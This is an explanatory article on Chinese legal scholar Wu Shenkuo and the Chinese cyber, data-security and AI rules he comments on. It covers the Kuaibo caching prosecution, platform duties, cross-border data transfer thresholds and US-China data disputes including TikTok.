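# Wu Shenkuo on Chinese cyber law, data security and AI legislation

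## Who Wu Shenkuo is and how China makes digital law

Wu Shenkuo (吴沈括) is a Chinese legal scholar and an associate professor in the Law School of Beijing Normal University (BNU). He works on cybercrime, data law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. His main field is criminal law, and much of his writing concerns the duties of internet platforms to the state and the public when users share illegal content. He also comments on new digital rules as China issues them. Those comments are hard to assess without knowing how the rules are made and who gets to explain them.

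Wu was already an associate professor in 2019, when he published a paper with He Luting, a judge at the Mentougou district court in Beijing. In *网络缓存的法律认定及其规制* ("The legal characterisation of network caching and its regulation"), Wu and He (2019) asked whether a video platform "distributes" a file in the legal sense when its servers copy it automatically. According to the author note, Wu belonged to both the university's criminal law institute and its law school, and the paper was part of a project on new information technology and the protection of personal information in criminal law, funded by the National Social Science Fund, a state grant programme. In 2016, Wu had written a magazine article on online gambling and the responsibility of platforms.

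Wu gave a keynote on "China's Rule of Law Practice on Artificial Intelligence" at the Cyber Rule of Law Forum in Hefei, in the eastern province of Anhui, on 10 June 2025. By then the law school was introducing him as "Associate Professor and Doctoral Supervisor". Chinese universities give the second title to staff who may take on PhD students, and not every associate professor has it. According to BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025), two bureaus of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, organised the forum with the university. A deputy director of the CAC and a deputy head of the national prosecution service also spoke.

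His employer is closer to lawmaking than law faculties in many countries are. In its brochure, Beijing Normal University Law School (2025) lists the criminal law institute as an observer at the United Nations intergovernmental expert group on cybercrime. It also says its teachers have made important contributions to drafting and revising laws, regulations and judicial interpretations (binding guidance from China's highest court or prosecution office on how to apply a law). These claims about the institution indicate that Wu has colleagues who help write the law, but not which texts, if any, he worked on himself.

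### The regulator and the order of rules

The CAC writes and enforces most Chinese rules on data and AI. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it more weight than its formal rank would suggest. Angela Huyue Zhang (2021), then director of the Center for Chinese Law at the University of Hong Kong, argued that the government's campaign against the big technology companies had emboldened the CAC, that its work would overlap with that of the antitrust regulator, and that its ambitions would strongly influence how platform businesses developed in China. Later events support her view of the CAC's growing influence, at least on rule-making, since it led the drafting of both rules discussed below as examples.

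The highest-ranking Chinese rules are laws (法律), which only the national legislature (the National People's Congress) or its Standing Committee can pass. One of these is the Cybersecurity Law, China's basic statute on network security. The legislature passed it in 2016, and the Standing Committee amended it in October 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The amended text took effect on 1 January 2026.

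The next level is the administrative regulation (行政法规), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Below that is the departmental rule (部门规章), which a ministry or regulator issues alone or with others. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services are a departmental rule, and their dates suggest how quickly one can be made. According to the official text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the CAC approved the measures at a meeting on 23 May. Six other bodies agreed to them, including the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The heads of all seven signed the text on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August without a vote by the legislature.

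The last word in the title of a Chinese legal document usually shows its rank: *fa* (法) for a law, *tiaoli* (条例) for an administrative regulation, and *banfa* (办法, "measures") for a departmental rule.

National standards (国家标准) fill in the technical detail, such as how a company should test its systems or sort its data. Most standards in this field are recommendations, but a company that ignores one may struggle to persuade an inspector that it met its duty under the statute. The National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee has run much of this work, and law professors help with the drafting. An undated biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology as leader of the committee's project on personal data protection. There is a lot of this lower-level material. *网络安全、数据治理与反垄断合集（上篇）* (2023),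 a collection of articles on cybersecurity, data and antitrust from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes standards and departmental rules arriving in quick succession after two new data statutes took effect in 2021.

A lower-ranking rule may spell out a higher one but may not contradict it, and drafters name the higher laws they rely on. Article 1 of the Interim Measures, for example, lists four. Companies that object to a new duty in a Chinese regulation therefore often argue that the higher law never provided for it.

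### From draft to rule

That argument came up over the Network Data Security Management Regulations, an administrative regulation meant to implement the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The CAC drafted it with other departments under the State Council's 2021 legislative plan. It published the draft on 14 November 2021 and invited comments, by email or by post to its data bureau, until 13 December (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2021).

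The US-China Business Council (2021), which represented more than 260 companies, replied on the last day. It welcomed the effort to clarify existing law but objected that parts of the draft went far beyond the three statutes. It said the drafters had widened the definition of "important data", mixed up personal privacy with network security, and blurred the lines between existing security regimes. It objected in particular to Article 35, on security assessments for data leaving the country, which it said repeated requirements of the Personal Information Protection Law and extended review to all data. It proposed limiting the article to important data, or to data held by companies that run critical infrastructure.

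A business lobby has an interest in finding overreach, but DigiChina, a Stanford University project, also described the draft as expanding the major data laws in places. It did so in the introduction to its English translation, *Online Data Security Management Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2021).

Nearly three years later, the State Council adopted the regulation on 30 August 2024. It issued the regulation on 24 September as Order No. 790, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. Article 1 of the draft listed its purposes as regulating data handling, keeping data secure, and protecting individual rights, national security and the public interest. In the final text, the State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the same article adds the aim of promoting the lawful, reasonable and effective use of network data. Companies would have liked that addition, but Chinese officials were adding similar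 phrases to many documents by 2024, and nothing in the two texts connects it to any particular comment. Chinese regulators don't usually publish the comments they receive or answer them individually, so outsiders can only compare the versions and guess why the text changed.

Proposed laws can also begin in a ministry, though only the legislature can pass them. The Ministry of Public Security drafted a Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law and released it for comment. *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, treated the bill as a tool of control at home and repression abroad.

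### The expert interpretation

When an important rule comes out, the issuing body often publishes explanations with it. One kind is a set of the regulator's own answers to press questions (答记者问). These texts tend to stay very close to the rule. In the one on the Interim Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the answer about scope repeats Article 2 almost word for word.

The other kind is the expert interpretation (专家解读), a signed commentary on why the rule matters and how to read it, typically written by a professor or a researcher at a state institute. Local governments and news sites reprint it, so it is the first explanation of the rule that many officials and company lawyers see.

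Jiang Yan wrote about the network data regulation in *健全数据安全法律制度 筑牢网络数据安全防线* ("Complete the legal system for data security, build a firm line of defence for network data"), which the government of Mengcheng, a county in Anhui, carried on its website. Jiang begins by calling the regulation highly significant for data security, personal information and the digital economy, and praises the drafting as "scientific" and "open-door", the official term for lawmaking that consults the public. The first section, on "deeply understanding" the importance of the regulation, starts from instructions by Xi Jinping, China's leader. Jiang presents the regulation as refining and implementing the three statutes above it. The US-China Business Council had disputed that relation, but it was reading the draft and Jiang the final text, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Jiang does not mention the dispute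 when making this point.

A text like this reveals very little about whether its author approves of the rule. The regulator has reason to choose commentators who will support its work, and a professor who thought the rule was a mistake would probably not be asked, or would decline. Nearly everyone who writes in this genre approves, so approval does not distinguish one writer from another.

Commentary is more useful where the writer had a choice, such as which articles to dwell on, how to read a vague term, or what the government ought to do next. Suppose a rule requires "necessary measures" and a scholar explains that a small company can satisfy this with a simple complaints channel. The regulator did not need the scholar to say this, so it may well be the scholar's own reading, and it almost certainly is if it also appears in the scholar's academic work. An invitation to write also indicates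 that the scholar has some standing with the regulator, even when the text itself is bland.

### Papers, speeches and press remarks

Wu's academic writing is much freer than this. In the 2019 paper, Wu and He wrote that the Cybersecurity Law, then two years in force, continued a "mistaken tendency" in the law on platforms' duties, and they called its clause on the social responsibility of network operators a reluctant compromise. They disagreed by name with a vice-president of the court that tried the case they were discussing. They also dismissed proposals for relying on social responsibility as roundabout, and cited Wu's own 2016 article on gambling among them, so he was presumably saying what he thought.

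There are two reasons for some caution. First, Wu wrote the paper with He Luting, and it does not separate their views. Second, the "mistaken tendency" was to excuse platforms from checking content before anyone complained, so the two wanted platforms to do more. In China, that criticism is safer to publish than a complaint that the state demands too much.

The keynote of June 2025 is harder to classify. In BNU Law School's summary, Wu praised the pragmatism and innovation of China's rule-making on AI and its concern for clarity and predictability, and expressed no reservations. Taken alone, this praise would carry about as much weight as an expert interpretation. But other speakers at the same event did complain. Shi Jianzhong, of China University of Political Science and Law, said that central legislation on data was slow and that administrative monopolies persisted in the opening of government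 data. Ding Daoqin, head of legal research at Douyin Group, which runs the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, objected that strict limits in copyright and privacy law had left AI developers short of good training data.

So the organisers tolerated at least some criticism, which gives Wu's approval a little more weight than it would have if everyone had approved. The difference is small because the law school, a host of the event, wrote the summary and may have trimmed it, and because speakers are unlikely to complain in a talk surveying the nation's achievements in front of the officials responsible for them.

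Press quotations are the least detailed source. Reporters covering a new rule usually quote a couple of sentences and leave out the reasons. The press is also not clearly separate from official channels. Legal Daily, a national newspaper on legal affairs, co-hosted the Hefei forum, and its president chaired the round table there. A remark in such a paper can still help date a position. If Wu told a reporter in 2024 something he had argued at length in 2019, that would be fair evidence that he had not changed his mind in between.

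## The Kuaibo case, platform duties and cybercrime

Kuaibo (快播) was a Shenzhen company that gave away software for sharing and watching videos online. In September 2016 the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing convicted the company and four people, Wang Xin, Wu Ming, Zhang Kedong and Niu Wenju, of disseminating obscene articles for profit. Police had seized four of Kuaibo's servers and extracted 29,841 video files. They identified 21,251 of these, about 71%, as obscene, and those files were the key evidence. But the servers had copied them automatically from videos that other people had put online, and this automatic copying is the subject of the 2019 paper by Wu and He.

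### How the servers worked

A cache is a store of copies kept close to whoever is likely to want them next. Kuaibo used one in a peer-to-peer network, in which users' computers send files to one another instead of fetching them from a central library. Wu and He quote the trial court's description and a later one by Fan Jun, a vice-president of that court. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. A website owner published a video with Kuaibo's free server program. Kuaibo's central dispatch server converted the file and issued a link.
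2. A viewer opened the link in Kuaibo's free player. The player asked the dispatch server which users online had the file, and downloaded it from them.
3. Once a video had drawn enough clicks in a set period, Kuaibo's cache servers, of which there were more than a thousand, saved a copy. Testimony at the trial put the threshold at 50 clicks in a week.
4. If a later viewer's download was too slow, Kuaibo's system picked the most convenient cache server, either the nearest or one on the same carrier, and that server sent the video directly.

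So nobody at Kuaibo had to choose a film. The company set the rule and the viewers' clicks did the rest.

In late 2013, Kuaibo's servers stopped storing whole files and began storing 32-megabyte fragments spread over several machines, which the system reassembled when a user pressed play. According to the appeal ruling of the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court, Wang had Zhang's technical department make this change to avoid the legal risks of pirated and obscene videos. Wu and He cite the finding in a footnote as an example of how often engineers adjust their caches, but it is also evidence that the company knew of those risks.

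### What 984 judgments can show

Wu and He say that caching now features heavily in court cases. Their evidence is a search of China Judgments Online, the official database, for the word "cache" (缓存), which found 984 judgments from August 2010 to August 2018. Of these, 766 were civil and 50 criminal, and they do not classify the other 168. They also count 508 copyright disputes and 469 cases involving infringement.

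The search shows that the word comes up in court mostly in civil suits, and often in copyright disputes. It can't show how judges ruled. It also counts cases in which a witness merely mentions a browser's cache, and it misses some cases because Chinese courts do not publish every judgment. The two chose Kuaibo because caching decided the outcome, because they thought criminal cases called for more care, and because the case was famous enough to get their argument read. Those are decent reasons for a case study, but the two did not choose Kuaibo for being typical of the 984, so their claims about platforms in general have to rest on their reasoning alone.

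### An act or an event

Criminal lawyers had been arguing over whether Kuaibo committed its crime by acting or by failing to act. Chen Xingliang of Peking University thought it had done both, because it neglected its network security management duty (a platform's legal duty to manage the security of its service and the illegal content on it) and supplied a caching service for obscene videos. Zhou Guangquan, another criminal law professor, called caching the core act of the case. Wu and He object that neither man had addressed whether caching is an act at all.

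Their own answer starts from the textbook distinction between acts, which depend on somebody's will, and events, such as a natural disaster or the passing of time, which change legal relations without it. China's Criminal Law uses "disseminate" for things people do, often listing it with making, copying, publishing and selling. The two infer that dissemination in law requires purpose and initiative. In their view, someone who spreads a file by uploading it or clicking a link for some purpose has disseminated it.

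The next premise is that a message online travels by being copied at one node after another, so every intermediary necessarily holds a copy for a while. The carrier of a letter, by contrast, normally keeps no copy. Everything anyone does online therefore spreads information in the technical sense, including things nobody would call dissemination. For example, if a company's staff fall for a phishing link and thieves take its data, the data spreads without the company disseminating it.

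Wu and He treat Kuaibo's caching the same way, because the dispatch server applied one algorithm to all files and could not tell lawful ones from unlawful ones. They answer the objection that Kuaibo designed the algorithm deliberately by arguing that this was general business conduct, aimed at no particular video, and that the law should judge the business as a whole.

Fan had taken the opposite view, that Kuaibo engaged in "conscious active conduct". Fan pointed out that its cache held very little except obscene and pirated videos, and that its dispatch server stepped in to deliver them. Wu and He answer the first point with an analogy. If a firm does both lawful and unlawful business but records only the unlawful part in its books, investigators who seize the books can't conclude that its business is mainly unlawful. That is true, but the prosecution only had to show that Kuaibo supplied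 obscene videos, not what share of its traffic was obscene, and the firm's books would still be good evidence of its unlawful sales. Wu and He's argument about intention is stronger. The cache probably filled up with pornography because viewers clicked on it, not because the company selected it.

### From safe harbour to a duty to check

Wu and He call a platform "guided-exchange" (引导交换型) when it steers what users send each other and provides no content of its own. Their examples are Baidu's search engine, the marketplace Taobao, the phone carriers and WeChat's messaging. A "self-supplying" platform, such as Sina's news service, also gathers or provides the content. Because many companies do both, Wu and He want the law to classify the conduct rather than the company. They see a guided-exchange platform as one big cache between sender and receiver, and what passes through it as technical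 dissemination. On this view, the platform should answer for how it guides the exchange, while users answer for the content.

This is why they reject safe harbour, the rule that spares a platform liability for users' content if it meets set conditions, such as removing the content after notice. The rule came from American copyright law in 1998, and China wrote a version into its own copyright regulations in 2006. They argue that a rule excusing platforms assumes the platforms disseminated the content or helped to, and that a platform that did neither has nothing to be excused for.

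The argument is neat but not strong. Legislators often write an exemption to settle a doubtful question before anyone has to litigate it. They can also give the same protection without an exemption. Li Honglei (2014), in *论互联网的规制体制* ("On the regulatory system of the internet"), quotes a German statute of 1997 under which a provider was responsible for other people's content only if it knew of the content and could block it without undue burden. The statute set a condition for liability without settling who disseminated the content.

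The paper's European evidence is mistaken. Wu and He write that the European Union was the first to confirm how unreasonable safe harbour is, when its Court of Justice struck down the "Safe Harbour agreement" in October 2015. That judgment was about an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, which shared only a name with the liability rule.

They want to replace safe harbour with the network security management duty, which platforms would perform before anyone complains. They concede that no platform can have people judge everything that passes through it, but it can run automatic checks, which they call procedural review as opposed to substantive review. They compare this to parcel delivery, where couriers once had to open and inspect what they carried and many now fulfil the same duty with a scanner.

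Wu and He suggest how Kuaibo could have scanned for illegal videos. The company could have indexed the files on its dispatch and cache servers and computed a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for each segment. It could then have automatically deleted or blocked links to illegal videos, even when the files were in fragments. Failing that, it could at least have made users register under their real names. Since 2012, a decision of the national legislature had required this of services that publish users' information. Wu and He conclude that Kuaibo was able to perform the duty but did not.

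A fingerprint can identify only a file that somebody has already judged illegal. Someone at the platform, a regulator or a shared database still has to do the substantive review of new files, and the paper does not specify who.

### The symmetry principle

Wu and He also argue that the duty has a deeper foundation in what they call the symmetry principle (对称原理). They write that scientists find symmetry throughout nature, and that since Einstein physicists have reasoned from symmetry to theory and only then to observation. They take from an article on management theory the idea that management, too, essentially means making things symmetrical. Applied to the internet, this means that the method should match the thing managed, so networks should be used to govern networks and technology to govern technology, today with big data and artificial intelligence.

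Symmetry has an exact meaning in physics, roughly that a law stays the same when you shift or rotate the system it describes. That has no bearing on who should police a video site. The principle is sensible enough as practical advice that automated systems need automated checks, but advice on how to perform a duty doesn't establish that anyone has that duty.

The same paper also contains a better basis for the duty. In 2012 the legal scholar Liu Wenjie compared online platforms to the managers of public venues, who owe reasonable care to the people they let in. Wu and He say they broadly agree with that standard. Unlike the symmetry argument, it explains why the duty falls on the platform, and it would have been enough to justify the duty on its own.

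### A platform that knows

If engineers at a company like Kuaibo find that most of the cache is pornography and leave the settings alone, the system runs exactly as before. By the test of purpose and initiative, the caching is therefore still a technical event.

Wu and He make an exception where evidence shows that a guided-exchange platform deliberately spread a specific piece of illegal information, or indulged its spread. The platform's conduct may then change category, which would change its liability. But this exception seems not to cover a company that knows its cache is mostly obscene without knowing anything about a specific video. That would give companies a reason not to inspect their videos.

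The management duty should close the gap because it requires the company to check, but neglecting that duty is a different wrong from spreading pornography and carries different penalties. China made it a crime for a provider to refuse to perform this duty only in 2015, after the redesign of Kuaibo's cache. On this theory, Kuaibo plainly broke its duty, but it is hard to say what crime it committed. The two never say whether the court should have acquitted.

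The 2013 redesign makes Wu and He's position harder to defend. If the appeal court was right about the motive, Kuaibo's management knew in general terms what the cache held and had it rebuilt with that in mind. Wu and He could reply that the company meant to escape liability, which isn't the same as spreading obscene videos. Still, the company went on serving those videos from a system it had altered because of them. After the redesign, "technical event" is no longer a good description, and Fan's "conscious active conduct" looks closer to the truth.

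### Liu Yanhong's limits on punishment

Liu Yanhong (2020), in *Web3.0时代网络犯罪的代际特征及刑法应对* ("Generational features of cybercrime in the Web 3.0 era and the criminal law response"), also wanted more from platforms, but worried much more than Wu and He about how prosecutors would use such a demand. Liu, then a law professor at Southeast University, objected to convictions for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" (寻衅滋事罪) over online posts. Some of the defendants had grievances about public affairs or their own treatment and went online after the proper channels failed them. Liu proposed that disturbing order in cyberspace should not be enough for a conviction, and that prosecutors should have to show substantive harm, meaning real harm or an imminent danger of it.

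Liu would also shift the focus of enforcement from individuals to platforms, because platforms now match, recommend and organise so much of what happens online. Like Wu and He, Liu thinks compliance with safe harbour should no longer be enough to clear a platform. But Wu and He fault the Cybersecurity Law for leaving platforms to wait for complaints, while Liu reads it as subjecting them to comprehensive supervision and a general duty to monitor.

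The main difference is over when a failure becomes a crime. Liu says that a provider commits the offence of refusing the network security management duty only if it failed in a duty set by a law or administrative regulation, a regulator ordered it to put things right, and it refused. It must also have acted intentionally, so carelessness is not enough. The order need not be in writing. In a Shanghai case, police twice called in a man named Hu and told him to stop selling unlicensed access to the foreign internet. They also warned and fined him. He carried on and made more than 200,000 yuan. The court held that he had committed the offence, and Liu agrees.

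A platform that never scans its cache, and has never been ordered to, is therefore in breach according to Wu and He, but has not committed this offence on Liu's reading. Liu's reading handles the problem of knowledge better, because a company that has received an order can't plead ignorance. The drawback is that a platform may profit from illegal content until a regulator acts. That seems acceptable for criminal punishment, since fines and licensing rules can deal with careless platforms.

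Liu also argues that copying online is so easy that counts of files and clicks soar, and that courts will punish too much if they apply offline thresholds to them. Liu would set higher thresholds for online versions of ordinary crimes. This bears directly on Kuaibo, whose servers could collect 21,251 obscene files through one setting, while a shopkeeper would have to make many decisions to sell that many discs.

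### The UN cybercrime convention

Wu has since taken up cybercrime treaties, speaking on 18 August 2025 at a forum in Beijing on the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. The convention is meant to help states act together against certain computer crimes and share electronic evidence of serious ones. Beijing Normal University's *16th Contemporary Criminal Justice Forum and 2nd BNU Foreign-related Legal Forum Convene* (2025) summarizes the remarks of Wu and five other speakers in a single sentence. They covered how states negotiated the convention, what it contains, and how China's criminal law and criminal procedure could connect with it. The summary does not attribute any position to Wu alone.

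The organisers billed the theme as China's response after the convention's implementation, but the convention was not yet in force. The General Assembly had adopted the text on 24 December 2024, and states began signing only on 25 October 2025, two months after the forum. The convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force, which Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, expected to take several years. Azerbaijan ratified on 15 April 2026, according to the entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

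China has a greater stake in the UN cybercrime treaty than in the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention, to which it is neither a party nor an observer. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, records that China consistently backed Russia's bids for a UN treaty instead. Critics abroad oppose the treaty largely because of that history. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025) that the convention gives authoritarian states a platform for state control of the internet and makes democracies complicit in repression. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* had already warned of significant risks to human rights when negotiators agreed the text in August 2024. They agreed it by consensus, so the governments that shared those worries did not block it.

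## Data security, personal information and disputes with the United States

In 2019, Wu and He criticized the Cybersecurity Law for letting platforms wait for complaints. It was then the only one of China's three data statutes in force. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law followed in 2021. Both deal with data rather than content, and most of their duties apply before anything has gone wrong, as Wu and He had wanted for content. The similarity does not necessarily mean their paper had any influence, since European data law already worked this way.

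### What each statute protects

The Cybersecurity Law protects network systems, their continued operation and the data on them. It applies to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a service over one, which includes almost any business with a website. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and railways, have the heaviest duties.

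The Data Security Law protects data for the sake of the state and the public as well as its owner. Article 3 of the official text (Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国数据安全法*, 2021) defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which includes paper files. The law grades data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. "Important data" carries extra duties, and "core data" is the grade above it. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Hu Minzhe (2021), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, noted in *开启数据安全治理新篇章* ("Opening a new chapter in data security governance") that core data appeared only in the final text. Core data is data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important matters of people's livelihood and major public interests.

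Article 4 of the Standing Committee's Personal Information Protection Law (*中华人民共和国个人信息保护法*, 2021) defines personal information as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and excludes properly anonymised records. The law applies to both companies and state bodies, with a separate section for state bodies.

The same database can fall under all three laws. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaching all of them. The regulator published a list of Didi's violations of users' privacy but withheld its findings on national security.

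### A running app sends its records abroad

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs an app for joggers with 600,000 users and wants a contractor in Singapore to handle customer support. The contractor needs names, phone numbers and email addresses. The engineers would like to send the users' running routes too.

Under the Cybersecurity Law, the company must secure its systems, keep network logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The law requires only operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China and to pass a security assessment before exporting any of it, and a company that runs a jogging app is very unlikely to be such an operator. When this was the only one of the three laws in force, the company could have sent the records abroad with little more than its users' consent.

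The Data Security Law raises a different problem because data can be sensitive in aggregate. The jogging routes of 600,000 people may trace the perimeter of a military base, even if no single route is of interest to the state. In early 2018, a public map of exercise routes from the American app Strava did this for several bases. If the routes are important data, the company needs a security assessment by the CAC, however few users are involved. The statute left ministries and regions to draw up catalogues of important data, but they were slow to do so, and for several years companies had to guess which data qualified.

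The CAC's Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows, issued on 22 March 2024, removed much of that uncertainty. A company may now assume that its data is not important unless an authority has told it otherwise or published a list that includes the data.

The Personal Information Protection Law makes the most work. The company has to tell users who will receive their information and why, and must get a separate consent for the transfer if consent is its legal basis. It must assess the risks and keep the assessment for three years. Then, unless an exemption applies, it needs one of three legal routes: a CAC security assessment, a standard contract with the recipient, or certification by an approved body. The 2024 provisions set the route by the number of people whose information the company has exported since 1 January of the current year:

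| People whose information has gone abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, nothing sensitive | None of the three routes |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Fewer than 10,000, sensitive information | Standard contract or certification |
| 1 million or more, or 10,000 or more with sensitive information | CAC security assessment |

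If the jogging company sends only contact details abroad, it falls in the second row and can sign a standard contract. But the law treats a record of someone's movements as sensitive, so the company has to apply to the CAC once it adds the routes of 10,000 users. A sensible company would keep the routes in China, which is presumably what the regulator wants.

Certification was the last of the three routes for exporting personal information to get detailed rules. In *以良法善治为网络强国建设筑牢网络安全法治根基*, a Legal Daily commentary for the national cybersecurity week, Wang Limei (2026) lists the certification measures among the past year's additions to the system.

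In *春和景明，波澜不惊* ("Bright spring, calm waters"), another team at Han Kun, Duan Zhichao, Hu Minzhe, Jin Jin and colleagues (2024), expected the provisions to cut costs sharply for companies whose transfers were strongly necessary or served only internal management. A travel site can now send a guest's details to a foreign hotel without using any of the three routes, and a multinational can send staff records to its head office if managing personnel requires it. Free-trade zones may also draw up negative lists of data that still needs clearance, and companies in the zone may export other data without it. The lawyers thought the regulator remained cautious about important data and sensitive information, and the thresholds support that view.

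Wu and He distinguish between procedural and substantive review. Applying the thresholds is procedural, and it is easy to do and hard to dispute because a computer can count users. A security assessment is substantive, since an official has to judge whether the transfer is necessary and whether the recipient's country will protect the data. The 2024 provisions moved a great many transfers from substantive to procedural review. The thresholds are somewhat crude, however. Because the count restarts each January, a company that exports the contact details of 90,000 new people every year never reaches a threshold, even though it will have sent 450,000 people's details abroad after five years.

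Criminal law, Wu's own field, has far lower thresholds. Under a 2017 judicial interpretation, someone who unlawfully sells or provides as few as 50 items of location data can be guilty of infringing citizens' personal information. For ordinary details such as names and phone numbers, the threshold is 5,000. If the jogging company sent its 600,000 contact records without any legal basis, it would have sent 120 times that number, and prosecutors would not need to show that anyone had misused any of them. Liu's objection to counting files and clicks online applies at least as well here.

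### The penalties since January 2026

Fines under the original Cybersecurity Law were low. An ordinary operator that neglected its security duties faced a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, and an operator of critical infrastructure at most 1 million. The amended law adds higher fines for greater harm. A large data leak can bring a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan. Li Heng and Chen Jun (2026) explain in *以良法善治筑牢网络安全“法治基座”*, another commentary from the same week, that especially serious harm, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, can bring a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan. They add that the amendment penalises the sale of key network equipment that has not passed security certification or testing. The amendment also refers officials to the general law on administrative penalties, which allows them to reduce or waive a fine, for example for a minor breach that the offender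 promptly corrects.

These amounts matter less to the jogging company than they seem to. Li Xiaodong's *以良法夯实网络安全法治根基* (2026) says the amended law requires operators that handle personal information to follow the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law too, and links the penalties under these laws. In practice, a company that exports personal information unlawfully is liable under those other laws. The maximum fine under the Personal Information Protection Law was already 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, well above any in the amended Cybersecurity Law.

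The change is larger for the platforms that Wu and He wrote about. The maximum fine for failing to stop the spread of banned content has risen from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan when the consequences are especially serious. But the duty to take material down still arises mainly when the platform discovers it, which is the rule Wu and He objected to. The higher fine gives platforms more reason to act on what they find, but it does little about a company like Kuaibo that would prefer not to look for banned content, unless inspectors also enforce the general duty to manage what users post.

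### Sovereignty over data

The Cybersecurity Law names cyber sovereignty (网络主权) among its purposes. Under this doctrine, a state has the same authority over the internet within its borders as over anything else there, and other states should not interfere with its use of that authority. Xi Jinping made the doctrine a theme of a speech at Wuzhen in December 2015. Data sovereignty extends it to information. In *数据主权的博弈与理论重构* ("Contests over data sovereignty and a theoretical reconstruction", 2025), Tang Zheng of Wuhan University defines data sovereignty as the concrete form that a state's sovereign powers take in governing data.

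States can assert such authority fairly easily, but its limits are hard to define. Tang lists four tests that states use: where the data is, where its effects fall, where the conduct took place, and who controls the data. Each is difficult to apply because data moves and companies store it in several places at once. Kuaibo's cache after 2013 illustrates this. If a company splits one video into fragments and keeps them on servers in three countries, the first test points to all three.

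China uses more than one of these tests. The Data Security Law applies to all data handling inside the country, and to handling abroad that harms China's national security, public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. The Personal Information Protection Law covers foreign companies that sell to people in China or analyse their behaviour. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on control, so American authorities with a valid order can demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction wherever the data is stored.

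The two countries can therefore make conflicting demands about the same data. An American court might order the jogging company to produce its users' records, but the Data Security Law bars the company from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without approval from the Chinese authorities. If it does so without approval and the consequences are serious, it can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence, and the managers responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan each. The American court can still insist, which would force the company to break one country's law or the other's. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign ban of this type does not take away an American court's power to order production.

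Article 43 of the Personal Information Protection Law also allows China to respond in kind if a foreign state takes discriminatory measures against it over personal information. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, first translated the response as "retaliatory" and then corrected it to "reciprocal". The corrected word implies that China may do what the other side did, which is a narrower power than punishing it.

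### American limits on data going to China

The United States had few general limits on exporting personal data until President Biden signed an executive order in February 2024. The Justice Department's rule under that order took effect in April 2025. It restricts or prohibits certain deals that would give China and five other countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk.

An American jogging app that hired a support contractor in China would come under this rule if it shared precise locations from more than 1,000 devices. It would have to meet federal security requirements to share the data, and it could not sell the data to a Chinese buyer. Both governments treat running routes as sensitive and set a threshold by volume, though the American threshold is lower, at 1,000 devices against 10,000 people. The American rule also applies to only six countries, while the Chinese thresholds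 apply to every destination. A Chinese official could fairly call the American rule discriminatory. An American official could answer that it does not restrict trade with most of the world, whereas Chinese companies need clearance to send large data sets even to a friendly country.

### TikTok

TikTok belongs to ByteDance, the Beijing company behind Douyin. The American case against it is that the Chinese government could obtain data on American users and influence what they see. Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* (2024) gave most weight to the risk of influence. It described the app as a tool for manipulating mass sentiment, owned by a company that could not in practice resist pressure from the Communist Party, and concluded that only separating TikTok from ByteDance would protect the United States.

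Mueller and Farhat of the Georgia Institute of Technology had doubted the whole approach in *TikTok and US national security*. They wrote that nobody had explained in detail how ownership of a single app could threaten an entire nation's security. They also objected to treating flaws in an app's code as proof of danger to the state, because that danger depends on political and military effects. It is fair to demand a detailed explanation of the threat, though this is harder to provide for a risk that may not yet have materialised. Jamestown's argument is mostly about capability and motive. It would justify precautions, but the case for a forced sale would be much stronger with proof that the party had steered TikTok's American feed.

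The House of Representatives passed a bill on 13 March 2024 that gave ByteDance six months to sell TikTok. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, noted that Beijing might not permit a sale and that six months might be too short. The Chinese government could block a sale because it had added personalised recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports in 2020. Congress extended the deadline to 270 days, and Biden signed the law in April. When the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, the justices relied on the collection of data from some 170 million American users and did not need to decide whether fear of manipulation would have justified the law on its own.

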